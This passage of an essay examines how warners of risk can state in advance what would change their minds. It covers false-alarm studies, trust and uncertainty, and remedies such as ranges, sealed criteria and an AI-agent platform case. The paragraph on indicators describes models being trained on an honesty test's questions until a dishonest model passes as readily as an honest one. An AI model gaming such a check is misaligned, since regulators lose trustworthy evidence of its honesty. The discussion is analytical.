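Some honest warners can't name a sensible criterion. If nobody understands how a hazard works, the sign a warner chooses may turn out to be irrelevant. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds, as the unstable answers in the institute's project suggest. Such warners can still give a rough range, or name the study needed before they could set a criterion.

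Naming a single indicator also encourages people to improve the indicator without reducing the risk. If an AI company knows that a regulator will relax oversight once models pass a particular honesty test, it can train models on similar questions until they pass. A dishonest model would then be about as likely to pass as an honest one, so a pass would be weak evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio near 1. Examiners deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret.

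The strongest of these objections is that a fixed rule may be worse than an expert's judgement. At Mount Ontake, an automatic rule would probably have saved lives in 2014, but it would also have closed the summit unnecessarily on other days. But a disconfirmation criterion doesn't have to be automatic. The warner can keep the right to override it, provided they announce the override when they make it and explain which fact the rule left out.

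### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A warner may also worry that one failed prediction will lead people to ignore the next warning. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the evacuation alarm in Carnation, Washington, has gone off by mistake so many times that when the mayor drives to the meeting point on high ground, "nobody's coming up".

Laboratory experiments show a milder effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made the 354 participants only moderately less willing to follow the advice, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

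Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared ways of wording the forecast. In one version, students played 100 rounds in which they could pay 75 tokens for protection or risk losing 100, so protection was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. That chance changed every round and averaged 50%. Some students saw the probability, some saw flat advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither.

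| What students saw | Paid when protection was worth it | Took the risk when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Students who saw only the advice were much less likely to buy protection when they should have than students who saw the probability, partly because they lost more faith in the forecast after it had been wrong. Bolton and Katok's statistical model estimates that each wrong forecast reduced the odds of a student departing from their usual choice when a later forecast called for it. The reduction was about 9% for students who saw only advice and about 5% for those who could see the probability. In a second experiment, students were told how the advice was calculated, but this did little to make up for not seeing the probability.

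Results in other settings vary. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

These people all received many warnings and soon learned whether each was right. Someone who warns of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe may issue one warning in a decade, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they suggest that after a year in which nothing happens, a warner who gave a 20% chance will lose less credibility than one who said "prepare now".

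### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The weather results suggest that admitting uncertainty doesn't reduce trust, since people trusted and followed warnings more when they included a probability. An experiment on search engines suggests the same. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, about 1,200 people rated search results shown with one of two notices or with none. Google's notice that "the results are changing quickly" had no effect on trust in accurate results. A notice about the sources' reputation lowered the average rating from 2.72 to 2.47.

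"My estimate may change in April" is more like the first notice, although opponents will try to present it as the second. Neither experiment involved a warner who named a disconfirmation criterion. Researchers could show people the same warning with and without a criterion and measure trust both at the start and after the criterion has been met, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to replace a single trigger with ranges. The plant scientist who warned of wheat rust would have gone from 10% to 50% on the strength of a fifth infected plot, which gives everyone a reason to argue about that plot. She could have divided the results more finely:

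| Infected plots | Chance of this result | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 or 4 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 to 9 | 15% | 40% |
| 10 or more | 10% | 65% |

These figures still average 20% and agree with her original commitment, but no single plot can now change her estimate by more than 25 percentage points. An opponent would also find them harder to quote as a promise to give up.

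Keeping the criteria sealed until after the deadline would help with misquotation and gaming. A warner could lodge them with a funder or regulator, or publish a hash of them, as the volcano forecasters at Axial Seamount do. The public can't use sealed criteria, so this suits cases where someone in authority can read them and act. It also doesn't get warners to set criteria in the first place, unless a funder requires it.

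Opponents can also write the criteria together. If Santer and Christy had agreed in 2011 on a satellite record, a start date and a trend that would count against the models, neither could have changed the start date afterwards, and a campaigner who misquoted the test would have had to contradict both. Such collaborations are slow and need willing participants, but they happen even on bitterly disputed subjects. Tetlock (2025) lists one, now in press, on whether indirect measures of racial attitudes predict discrimination.

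The last remedy is to give people credit for changing their minds in public. In the payoff table, standing down as promised scored only two units lower than silently persisting, so a modest reward would reverse the choice. If the sign appears, the warner would lose nothing and might gain a reputation for having predicted it.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *How a Prediction Dies*, propose measuring this with a "voluntary self-refutation rate", the share of terminated claims that the author ended under a clause registered in advance. They expect this rate to be lower when authors have more at stake.

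So far the proposal rests on one case, from AITRAP, a platform where AI agents explore problems and register claims about one another's behaviour. On 19 October 2026 an author claimed that most links between subject areas would continue to come from a single line of work, as five of the first nine had. Other agents objected that the terms were undefined, and after three challenges the claim was in its fourth version, with a 50% threshold and a deadline. Four days later, nine of 79 links had come from that line of work. The author declared the claim false and gave up the stake, although the platform had no "refuted" status to select.

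The author's first count wrongly gave zero out of 79 because of a programming error. The fourth version required the program to reproduce the original nine results, and this check caught the error. Lei and Lei admit that the rule should have allowed for statistical uncertainty, though this made no difference here because the figure was 11% and the threshold was 50%.

The proposed rate counts only claims that have ended, so an author who never withdraws a warning does not lower it. A community with 99 warnings left open indefinitely and one honest retraction would score 100%. Dividing instead by all claims whose deadlines have passed would fix part of this, and separately counting the claims that never had a deadline would show how many the rate still leaves out.
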